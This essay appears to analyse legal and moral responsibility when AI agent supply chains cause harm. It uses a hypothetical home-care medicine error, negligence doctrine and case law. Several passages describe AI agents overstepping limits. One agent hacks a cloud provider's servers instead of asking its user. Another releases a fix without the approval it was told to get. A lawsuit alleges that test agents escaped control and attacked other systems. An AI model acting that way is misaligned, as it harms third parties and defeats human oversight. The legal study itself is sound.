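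*What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a merely random collection can't bear responsibility of its own, because no relationship joins its members into a further entity. The companies in an AI chain are not a random collection, since contracts are relationships of a sort. Van de Poel and colleagues describe an intermediate category, the occasional collection, whose members share no aim but can reasonably be expected to organise themselves to avoid harm. The system provider and its suppliers might qualify. It is harder to expect the memory vendor and the gateway provider to coordinate, since they have no contract with each other and may not know that they serve the same customer.

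Even if the chain were an agent, that would not help the patient much, because a chain has no money to pay compensation and nobody can order it to change its procedures. Thompson similarly argues that when organisations are held responsible, the consequences still fall on their members, and individual officials still have to respond.

### Naming an overseer in advance

Thompson's own solution puts more weight on who must prevent the next failure than on who caused the last one. After a failure, an independent investigation separates individual mistakes from faults in how the organisation works. Specific people then become responsible for monitoring those faults and fixing them or recommending changes. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame, however many people contribute to the next failure.

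Thompson's example, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, resembles an AI chain because it involved several companies. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. Thompson also blames the design of government oversight. Several agencies shared the work but none had overall authority, and the main regulator had to both promote and police drilling. He supports separating those two tasks and adding a citizens' advisory council whose members would be more willing to challenge the experts.

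This involves more people, as Thompson admits, but the new ones have a narrow job and no conflicting interest. He is more wary of adding layers of overseers, since somebody must then oversee the top one.

In the home-care case, the system provider is the obvious overseer because it chose the parts and could insist that the gateway report every change of model. But a small software firm may have little power over a large gateway or model provider, whereas a government can reorganise its own agencies. Hopkins and colleagues are right that people build these chains and could design them differently, but the people with the most influence over the design may have the least reason to change it.

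The firms could try to agree on who does what. In their book, Van de Poel and colleagues suggest involving the participants in designing a fair procedure for distributing responsibilities. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that this will work, because people who disagree about what fairness means may also disagree about whether a distribution is fair. Commercial interests would probably make agreement even harder.

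Assigning duties in advance is still the most practical of the philosophical replies, because it gives firms a reason to look beyond their own component. But it does little for someone who is harmed before those duties are assigned.

### Taking responsibility without blame

A firm can also accept responsibility without admitting fault. The home-care company might apologise to the patient, explain what happened, pay compensation and turn approval back on, while maintaining that it followed the manual. Van de Poel and colleagues distinguish deserving blame from having to compensate, which allows for this, although they note that some people see blame as a condition of moral liability. Strict liability is a legal counterpart.

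For the patient, this may be the best reply. They get money and an explanation from somebody they know, without waiting for others to settle who was at fault. But it can end the search for causes too early. Thompson observed in 1980 that officials who publicly accept full responsibility often strengthen their own position and block inquiry into what everyone else did. If the home-care company pays and the matter ends there, the gateway may keep switching models without notice.

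The company may also be unable to afford €900,000, and an apology from it cannot repair components that other firms control.

### Is the gap mostly missing information?

A more sceptical reply is that there is usually no gap in responsibility. People were responsible, but either we don't know enough about what they did or they are avoiding the question. Nissenbaum thought that people sometimes fail to step forward because they are puzzled and sometimes because they want to escape blame. Some philosophers go further and argue that harm from AI has an abundance of responsible people.

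*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) defends a version of this view. Different people set every machine learning system's training objective, choose its training data, and decide where to deploy it, what to ask it and how to respond to problems. Hilbert proposes that courts trace these choices and grade each actor's responsibility by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. By that standard, the home-care company's decision to stop checking repeat orders counts for a lot, because it concerned exactly the kind of order that went wrong, while the model provider's choice of a training objective counts for much less. It's less clear where Hilbert's scheme would put a memory service or a gateway, since neither trains the model or decides what the agent is for.

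Thompson also thinks investigators give up too easily on finding who was responsible. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals and wrote of a "failure of imagination". He argues that this weakened its proposed reforms, because the report didn't show which roles needed to change. A review of an AI incident that blames only "complex interactions" would have the same defect.

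Better information would settle much of the PocketOS dispute, since the limits on Railway's tokens and the state of the backups are matters of fact, but it would settle less in the home-care case. Even if the patient obtained every log, prompt and contract in the chain, the memory vendor would still say that it had warned its customers, and the gateway's operator would still say that the gateway had followed its rules. They would still need to settle what the firms owed each other and the patient, including whether disclosing a weakness is enough when other firms will build on the component and patients will depend on it. Hilbert counts the question of who owes what share, when many contributors build one system, among those that existing law does not yet answer.

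## When is a firm liable for carelessness or for what its agent does?

The patient in the home-care case has no contract with the company's suppliers, so they need another legal ground to recover money from the memory vendor or the gateway. In common law countries such as England and Singapore, and in most of the US, that ground is usually negligence. The patient must prove four elements against each firm they sue: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and a loss that is not too remote a consequence of the breach.

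A victim can also argue for attribution, which means treating an AI agent's actions as those of the firm behind it. This can spare the victim from having to investigate the chain at all. So far, courts have mostly attributed such actions to the deployer.

### An agent that broke into a server

The IMDA group invented a case to work through negligence. Company Y offers a computer-use agent, which operates a web browser by clicking and typing. Alice, a consumer, uses it as a personal assistant. She keeps her contact and card details in a document hosted by cloud provider Z, and with every new task she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

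One day Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It hacks into Z's servers instead. The hack prolongs Z's outage and makes other customers' files public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's recorded reasoning shows that it classed the hack as high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice, but expected her to be asleep and the class to fill up.

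Z and its customers want compensation. The group listed what each actor controlled and what reasonable care might have required of it:

| Actor | What it controls | What reasonable care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, safety tests, limits on use | Training the model to follow instructions, guardrails against illegal or harmful acts, disclosure of where these fall short |
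| Tool provider | The browser tool's code and access rules | Possibly blocking sites known to be harmful; the tool itself worked correctly |
| System provider (Y) | Prompts, choice of tools, approval features | Testing whether the agent obeys instructions and avoids illegal acts, offering human oversight, disclosing remaining risks |
| User (Alice) | Instructions, monitoring, approvals | Telling the agent to ask first, and some monitoring |
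| Cloud provider (Z) | Its own security, but almost nothing about the agent | Industry-standard security, and possibly measures to keep agents out |

This favors Alice. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user" and worried that constant monitoring would be a heavy burden for someone using a general-purpose assistant. The firms' liability depends on the four elements of negligence.

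### A duty to strangers

Under Singapore law, a duty of care requires that the damage was reasonably foreseeable and that the two parties were in sufficient proximity, meaning a close and direct relationship. Policy reasons can still rule out a duty. The IMDA group generally agreed that each actor could have foreseen that its own negligence might harm Z and Z's customers. Proximity was harder to establish because Y had no dealings with Z's customers, and if it owed them a duty, it might owe one to everyone.

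There are also arguments for a duty to the people an agent might harm. Firms intend their agents for use at scale, and people already expect firms to fix security holes for everybody's benefit. Some members of the group also argued that a firm with more control over an agent is closer to the agent's potential victims, because the firm ought to have them in mind. The group did not settle where such a duty would end.

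In the home-care case, the company clearly owes the patient a duty because it undertook their care. The system provider and the tool provider probably do too, because they supply software for ordering medicines and know that patients will take the medicines ordered. The memory vendor, the gateway and the model provider sell general-purpose services and may not know that anyone uses those services to order medicines. The patient is almost as much a stranger to them as Z's customers are to Y.

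The patient does have one advantage over Z's customers, who lost only money. Courts are generally more willing to find a duty to avoid physical injury than a duty to avoid pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage.

### Less than reasonable care

A firm breaches its duty if it does less than a reasonable firm in its position would have done. The IMDA group generally thought that a firm falls short if it puts too few safeguards on what it controls, but members disagreed about how much to expect from model providers. Some would expect providers to address only general risks such as false output, bias and data leaks. Others thought providers should take strong precautions and disclose more because they control the model.

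A court would probably find the home-care company in breach for switching off pharmacist approval, because the order was for medicine and the company put nothing in the pharmacist's place. The company's best defence is that a repeat order looks routine, and the group itself discussed a graduated system in which people authorise significant decisions while software handles routine, low-risk tasks and flags exceptions.

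The system provider could have refused to let customers remove the last human check without adding another safeguard. In a working document on the value chain, the group listed errors that the supplier of an orchestration layer might make, including selecting the wrong model and continuing after a critical failure without an alert. The gateway's silent switch to a weaker model resembles both, which strengthens the case against its operator. The operator would answer that an outage is not a critical failure and that customers pay it to keep requests moving.

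The liability of the memory vendor and the backup model's provider depends largely on whether a warning counts as reasonable care. The group accepted that it can, but found it hard to say which risks the supplier of a general-purpose agent should name. The memory vendor's warning that records can lag is at least specific enough for the system provider to act on. Advice to check important outputs is less useful, because it applies to any model's output. Firms may also use disclaimers to limit the duty of care itself.

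The tool provider is the least likely to be held liable. Its interface worked as intended, as the browser tool did in Alice's case, so the patient would have to argue that it should have included an extra safeguard.

### What each breach caused

A careless firm is liable only for the loss its carelessness caused. Courts usually begin by asking what would have happened without the breach. If Alice had forgotten to tell her agent to ask first, her omission would probably have made no difference, since the agent disregarded that instruction when she did give it.

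The same test gives different answers for different firms in the home-care case. If the memory vendor had returned the current record, the patient would presumably have received the right medicine and lost nothing. If the gateway had reported an error and the application had held the order, the patient would still have lost €300,000 from waiting, so the switch accounts for at most the other €600,000. For the company, the answer depends on what a pharmacist would have checked, because one who compared the order with the care notes would have stopped it, while one who saw only the finished order might have signed it.

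Causation is harder to prove against firms further up the chain, because their breach may be a failure to tell another firm something. Suppose the backup model's provider should have published how often its model misses contradictions. The patient must then show that the system provider would have read the figure and chosen another backup. If the claim is that the system provider tested too little, the patient must show that better tests would have revealed the problem and led to a change. Often only the firms have the records needed to prove this.

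### Foreseeable harm by an unforeseeable route

A firm can be liable for carelessness even if it could not have predicted exactly what its agent would do. The IMDA group explained that the firm generally needs to have been able to foresee only the type of harm, not how it came about. The group cited *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963. Workers had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The boy won because burns are a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

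In the group's example, a company runs a trading agent that causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen financial loss, if only from bad trades.

The outcome of a case may depend on how the court describes the event, because one event can fit several descriptions. Alice's agent caused financial loss, which is an ordinary risk of an assistant that makes bookings with a credit card. It also broke into a cloud provider, which the group thought was arguably an abnormal and disproportionate escalation from everyday errands.

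Some members would avoid this problem by treating unpredictability itself as foreseeable, because everyone who builds or uses agents knows that they find unexpected ways around obstacles. One member described an agent that had fixed a bug but needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way to release the fix without approval. The group replied that foreseeing that something will go wrong is not enough unless it can be narrowed to a type of harm.

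This part of the law favours the patient in the home-care case. Any supplier of software for ordering medicines can foresee that a wrong order may make somebody ill. The coincidence of an old record and a weaker model is only how the harm happened. The memory vendor, the gateway and the model provider have a better argument only if they had no reason to expect medical customers.

The group's most troubling conclusion was that the break-in could have happened even if everyone in Alice's chain had taken reasonable care. Z and its customers would then recover nothing in negligence, however large their losses. A majority of the group still thought the common law could deal with many cases involving agents. The home-care patient has a stronger claim than Z's customers because several firms in the patient's chain did something a court could criticise.

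### Treating the agent's act as the firm's own

In agency law, one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to deal with others on the principal's behalf, and the agent's authorised acts bind the principal. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in this sense. The firms in the chain can be agents, but a supplier is usually an independent contractor, and a business is not ordinarily liable for a contractor's negligence as it would be for an employee's. Courts have mostly taken the simpler approach of treating the software's output as the company's own conduct.

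That is simple enough when liability depends only on what a company did, but sometimes it also depends on what the company knew. The IMDA group discussed *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a glitch at a cryptocurrency exchange led a customer's algorithm to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's operator wanted to reverse the trades, which required showing that the other side knew of the mistake. The majority of the Singapore court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the algorithm, and let the trades stand. The minority thought the test should be whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error.

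Those algorithms followed fixed rules, so a programmer could predict what they would do. With an AI agent, the programmer may never have considered the choice at issue. If courts looked only at what the programmer knew, a firm could escape rules that depend on knowledge because its agent acted unexpectedly.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known attribution decision concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website and a very small sum. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot to ask about bereavement fares after a death in the family in November 2022. According to its answer, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

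In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small claims body, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Rivers also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another.

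The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers had to find that Air Canada had been careless as well as attribute the chatbot's words to it. Rivers found carelessness without examining how the chatbot was built or tested. The airline did not say what kind of chatbot it was, and the decision does not mention whether another firm supplied it. The reasoning is sensible but doesn't carry much legal weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on private law, called it "a low-level decision" and the analysis rather superficial.

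### Two German rulings

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted two affiliated publishers a preliminary injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). In January, searches for one of their trading names together with the German word for "scam" had produced AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes for some searches. The summaries associated the publishers with subscription traps and with bills for phone calls that never took place.

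*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that under German law, a search engine operator that merely lists other people's pages is normally liable only after somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. But the Munich judges held Google directly liable for its AI overviews because these had their own wording and structure, and connected the publishers with another company although none of the linked pages did so. Google had also introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

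Google argued that users know they must check AI-generated text against the links. The judges replied that being able to check a statement does not excuse whoever made it, and that the overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable. They were also concerned that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody might have to correct less obvious ones, since the publishers couldn't sue the websites, which had never made the false statements.

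The injunction prohibits most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It did not require proof of fault, but it awards no damages, which would normally require fault under German law. Google said in June that it intended to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

Google ran both the AI and the search page, so the judges did not have to choose between firms. A case decided on 12 May by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm comes closer to a chain of separately governed components. The chatbot on a cosmetic clinic's website had wrongly described the two doctors who ran the clinic as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that an outside firm had developed it and trained it on website text that contained no such claim.

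The Hamm judges nevertheless treated the answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct. They noted that after a consumer association complained, the clinic easily had the chatbot changed with a new instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". Under this reasoning, a chatbot's answers count as the deployer's own commercial conduct if the deployer can decide how the system communicates with the public, even if it doesn't control the underlying model. In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice permitted.

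DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the Hamm and Air Canada cases and finds signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbot answers as to ordinary web pages. Vetrugno adds decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg and describes the German courts as converging, though they applied different statutes.

Deployers are the first to be sued because the victim knows who they are, and because deployers present the output as their own and can change it or take it down. A court can establish all of this without identifying which component failed. In the home-care case, attribution would make the wrong order the company's own, and the patient could ignore the gateway. But the patient wants damages, not an injunction, so in a negligence claim they would still have to show that the company was careless.

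### A supplier as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the claimant sued a software supplier rather than the employers that deployed its software, which receives and screens job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

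US anti-discrimination statutes apply to employers, and they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Federal district judge Rita Lin ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024) that a supplier can be such an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the supplier uses people or software.

Lin also explained which suppliers are not agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker and the email provider that delivers the rejections have no part in the decision. Workday's tools were different because, as Mobley described them, they recommended some candidates and rejected others.

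Like the Munich judges, Lin was concerned about a gap in liability. At the hearing, she asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent either, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

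The ruling came at an early stage, when the court had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday was an employment agency. She allowed the disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, claims under California law can also proceed because Workday is headquartered there.

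Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, which the court provisionally allowed to go ahead as a group action in May 2025. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject wider class actions. A hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

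A supplier can use the chain in its defence, as Workday does. It says that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that the employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. Two different companies built the three features at issue. Workday also says that the applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it may be hard to show that the software made a difference.

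Under Lin's distinction, the system provider in the home-care case resembles Workday, since its agent prepares and sends orders that the company's staff would otherwise handle. The memory vendor is closer to the maker of the spreadsheet. The gateway is harder to place because it chooses the model that drafts the orders but doesn't decide on them. However, Lin was interpreting the word "agent" in discrimination statutes, so the ruling doesn't make any of these firms liable for a patient's injury.

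### The defence that California removed

Since 1 January 2026, a firm sued in California over harm allegedly caused by AI has not been able to argue in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code, and it applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Baker Botts, a law firm, notes that some developers had tried this defence.

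According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the rule preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. The bill did not list these when its sponsor introduced it in January 2025.

If the home-care case happened in California, the patient would therefore still face most of the arguments described above. AB 316 would stop every firm from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but each could still blame the others. The gateway's operator, for example, could say that the memory vendor supplied the wrong record, that the home-care company removed the pharmacist, and that the operator itself had no reason to expect a medical customer. AB 316 creates no duty of care, does not rank the firms and contains no formula for dividing the loss.

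Courts will also have to distinguish the forbidden argument from permitted ones. A firm presumably can't argue that the model chose the old medicine on its own. But the law allows arguments about causation, so the firm can argue that nothing it could have done would have changed the model's choice. A good lawyer may be able to recast the first argument as the second.

Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* may also leave out some suppliers, because it defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A memory service that only stores and returns text might not qualify, although one that uses a model to select relevant notes probably would.

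### California's case against OpenAI

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleges that AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked other organisations' computer systems. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The state is suing OpenAI for public nuisance, a wrong that affects the community as a whole, and under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. It is not suing for negligence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and misled people about its safeguards. The state wants an order to remove the danger, an injunction and civil penalties.

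Public nuisance may avoid the problem the IMDA group saw with Z's customers, because the state acts for the public and does not need to show that OpenAI had a close relationship with any particular victim. But neither claim is designed to compensate victims, who would have to bring their own cases.

Bonta also argues in the complaint that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. This is close to the argument of the IMDA members who thought that unpredictability could itself be foreseen, but Bonta names a specific type of harm, cyberattacks, which OpenAI had itself warned about for years.

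If the court accepts this argument, other claimants will probably try it against firms whose agents cause harm that those firms had publicly predicted. The argument would be less useful in a dispute between suppliers. The case concerns OpenAI's own agents, running on its own models in its own tests, so the court does not have to decide how responsibility is shared along a chain.

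## When does US law hold a component's maker liable?

Under US product liability law, the patient in the home-care case may not have to prove carelessness, because a firm that sells a defective product can be strictly liable to the people the product injures. But the patient would have to persuade a court that an AI agent is a product, that this one was defective, and that the firm being sued is responsible for the defect. The last is difficult to show if the firm supplied only one component.

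### Three kinds of defect

| Kind of defect | What the victim must show | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item departed from its maker's own design | The tampered LiteLLM packages, which contained code that the company never meant to ship |
| Design | The design itself was unreasonably dangerous | A memory service that returns old records without their dates |
| Warning | The maker left out a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk | A gateway that does not tell customers when a weaker model is answering |

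Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects, where the maker is liable however careful it was. This category rarely fits a model that misses a contradiction, because the model is usually working as its provider built it. Claimants still plead manufacturing defects, as in *St. Clair v. X.AI*, where a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images. According to the National Law Review, she claims all three kinds of defect.

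Courts use two main tests for design defects, which a law firm's article on Mondaq applies to chatbots. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is hard to apply to parts deep in a chain, since an ordinary patient has no expectations about a gateway. Under the risk-benefit test, a product is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits, and many courts also want the victim to describe a reasonable alternative design. A patient relying on this test must therefore show something close to carelessness by the designer, even in a strict liability claim.

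### Is an AI agent a product?

Under the classic definition, a product is a physical object. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, also includes things that are distributed and used similarly enough to physical objects, such as electricity, but it excludes services.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a lawsuit over a chatbot app, reviews how courts have applied product liability to software. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products, so a mother who blamed a video game for her son's stabbing could not use product liability against its maker. They disagree about platforms. In 2022, a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product after a Lyft driver hit someone who said the app had distracted the driver. In 2023, a California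 state court thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal court in the same state allowed product claims over specific functions of social media platforms.

Some commentators doubt that these decisions will spread. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that Amazon has faced strict liability for helping to distribute physical goods, not for its software. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed addictive features, but the finding was one of negligence, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The article calls for California to recognise such features as products. The EU already treats software as a product by statute, and a National Law Review article describes a US Senate bill that would apply product liability standards to AI tools.

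An AI component supplied over the internet is harder to classify as a product than an app is. A phone user downloads the app, but the home-care company's software only sends requests to the memory vendor's computers and gets text back. The vendor can plausibly call that a service. It could also argue that the outdated record is information, like the contents of a book. The patient's best response would be to argue that the defect is in the retrieval rules, which selected the record and left out its date.

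### When a part is sound but the whole is not

Suppose a court does treat the agent as a product. Under the component parts doctrine, set out in section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the maker of a part is not automatically liable for harm that the finished product causes. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a California jury instruction, quotes the state supreme court's summary in *Webb v. Special Electric*. The supplier is liable only if one of these is true:

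1. The component was itself defective and caused the injury.
2. The supplier took part in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the injury.

Fischer (2002) illustrates the first route with an example from an earlier Restatement, in which raw coffee beans are contaminated with arsenic. The beans are dangerous whatever the roaster does with them. If the beans are sound and the roaster burns them, the grower isn't liable. According to an article from The Florida Bar, a supplier of sound parts generally doesn't have to warn people about the finished product either. Otherwise, every maker of switches or valves would have to study all the machines its customers build.

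For the second route, the Restatement requires *substantial* participation. When the Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), it cited the Restatement's comment e for the doctrine's limits. Under that comment, a supplier may participate substantially if it designs a part specially for the finished product, helps adapt the product to the part, or plays a large role in deciding which part to use. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about the part is not enough.

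When sound components cause harm in combination, the first route is unavailable because no component is defective, and the second is unavailable against suppliers that took no part in the integration. That leaves the firm that combined the components. In an AI chain this is often the system provider, which may be much smaller than its suppliers.

### Warning about other firms' parts

A maker may also sell equipment that is safe alone but becomes dangerous with someone else's part. Most of the law on this comes from cases about asbestos on ships. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the family of a former US Navy serviceman sued the makers of valves and pumps on his ship over his exposure to asbestos in insulation and replacement parts made by other firms. The California Supreme Court ruled for the defendants. It held that a manufacturer is liable for harm from another firm's product only if its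 own product contributed substantially to the harm, or if it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the products.

Behrens and Horn, in *Liability for Asbestos-Containing Connected or Replacement Parts Made by Third-Parties*, defended this approach and called it the majority rule. But the US Supreme Court took a less protective line in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), which also concerned Navy sailors and asbestos. Under that decision, a manufacturer must warn if:

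- its product requires the other firm's part;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use; and
- it has no reason to believe that users will realise this.

A product can "require" a part because the manufacturer tells buyers to add it or because the product is useless without it. The three dissenting justices would have left the duty to warn with whoever made the dangerous part.

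*DeVries* binds courts only in maritime cases, but its reasoning fits AI chains well. A gateway is useless without models, and its operator probably knows more than most customers about how much worse a backup model is. A victim would have difficulty meeting the second condition, because the operator may not know that anyone uses the gateway and model together for something dangerous.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

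The most important US ruling so far on an AI supplier's liability for a component came in a lawsuit over a child's death. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to it and withdrew from family and school life. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after messaging with one of the characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

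Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and its output protected speech. In the order of 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. Garcia had complained about what the characters said, but also that the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let them exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She concluded that the app was a product for claims arising from its design, but not for claims arising from the ideas expressed in it. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech.

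Hilbert describes *Garcia* as treating an entire AI chatbot as a product, but Conway did not go that far. The distinction between design and content matters for agents. A complaint that the home-care agent lacked a mandatory check is about design, while a complaint that the model wrote the wrong medicine's name seems to be more about content.

Conway also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty in negligence, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. Florida's test for duty was easier for the claimant to meet here than the proximity requirement that the IMDA group worried about.

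#### Google as the maker of a part

Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia's case against Google depended on its history with Character Technologies. The startup's two founders had developed a conversational model called LaMDA while working at Google, which declined to release it publicly. They left in 2021 to form Character Technologies. Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehired both founders.

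Conway applied Florida's version of the component parts doctrine, which has the same two routes. If Garcia meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, that would not make Google a supplier. But Garcia also alleged that the app's model was invented and initially built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.

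On substantial participation, Conway relied on the allegation that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud service and specialised chips. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a supplier was not a substantial participant even though it had designed seats together with the carmaker Saturn. The alleged defect was the model's human-like manner, which Garcia said had led her son to read too much into its words.

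The reasoning about participation is weak, because a supplier can be indispensable without helping to decide how its part fits into the product. Nearly every AI application needs somebody's chips, so if indispensability were enough, the second route would cover most cloud companies. The order can be read more narrowly, since Conway stressed elsewhere in it that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

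That passage concerned a separate claim that Google had aided and abetted the app maker's wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it, so a firm that provides only routine services is not liable. Conway found the allegations sufficient because Google's employees had researched the dangers of its models. A memory vendor that sells the same service to everyone and has never heard of the home-care company would have a good defence.

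Readers of the order disagree about its reach. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the component ruling historic in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, while a Google spokesperson denied that the company had created any component of the app. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* concludes that the whole AI supply chain could end up in court. That is possible, but few suppliers have ties like those between Google and Character.AI, which Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists. The court also had to accept Garcia's allegations as true at that stage.

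Garcia's case produced no finding that Google supplied a component, and no appeal decision on whether cloud computing can be one. Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, according to the National Law Review. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The agreements also covered families' lawsuits in Texas, Colorado and New York, and Dawn reported that the terms were not public. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

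### Lawsuits since Garcia

Later claimants have also sued more than one company, but few of their suits would test the doctrine. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT was a defective product that had validated the son's delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) describes the suit as the first against an AI company over harm to a third party. Adams's position resembles the home-care patient's, since neither used the system. In March 2026, Rita Chesterton also sued both companies, saying that long conversations with ChatGPT had caused her severe psychiatric problems (NJBIZ, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*).

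OpenAI makes both the model and the app in these cases, so plaintiffs don't need the component parts doctrine to hold the model's maker liable. Microsoft's position could raise the question of who else is liable for the product, but the rulings so far have been procedural. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court judge coordinated at least nine lawsuits against OpenAI. In April 2026, a federal judge ruled that the state court suit by Adams's estate was not enough reason to dismiss a separate suit by the son's estate, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

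Some claimants do not sue the supplier. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders but did not name Google as a defendant (*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies*).

### Who would be liable for the wrong medicine?

If the home-care case came before a US court that accepted the agent as a product, the patient could be protected without having bought it, because many states protect bystanders too. Florida extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted in *Garcia*.

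The system provider faces the greatest risk of liability. It assembled the finished product, so it can't invoke the component parts doctrine. The patient would argue that the design was defective because it let a customer turn off pharmacist approval without putting anything in its place. The patient could easily describe a safer alternative, in which the agent still required approval for any order that a backup model produced.

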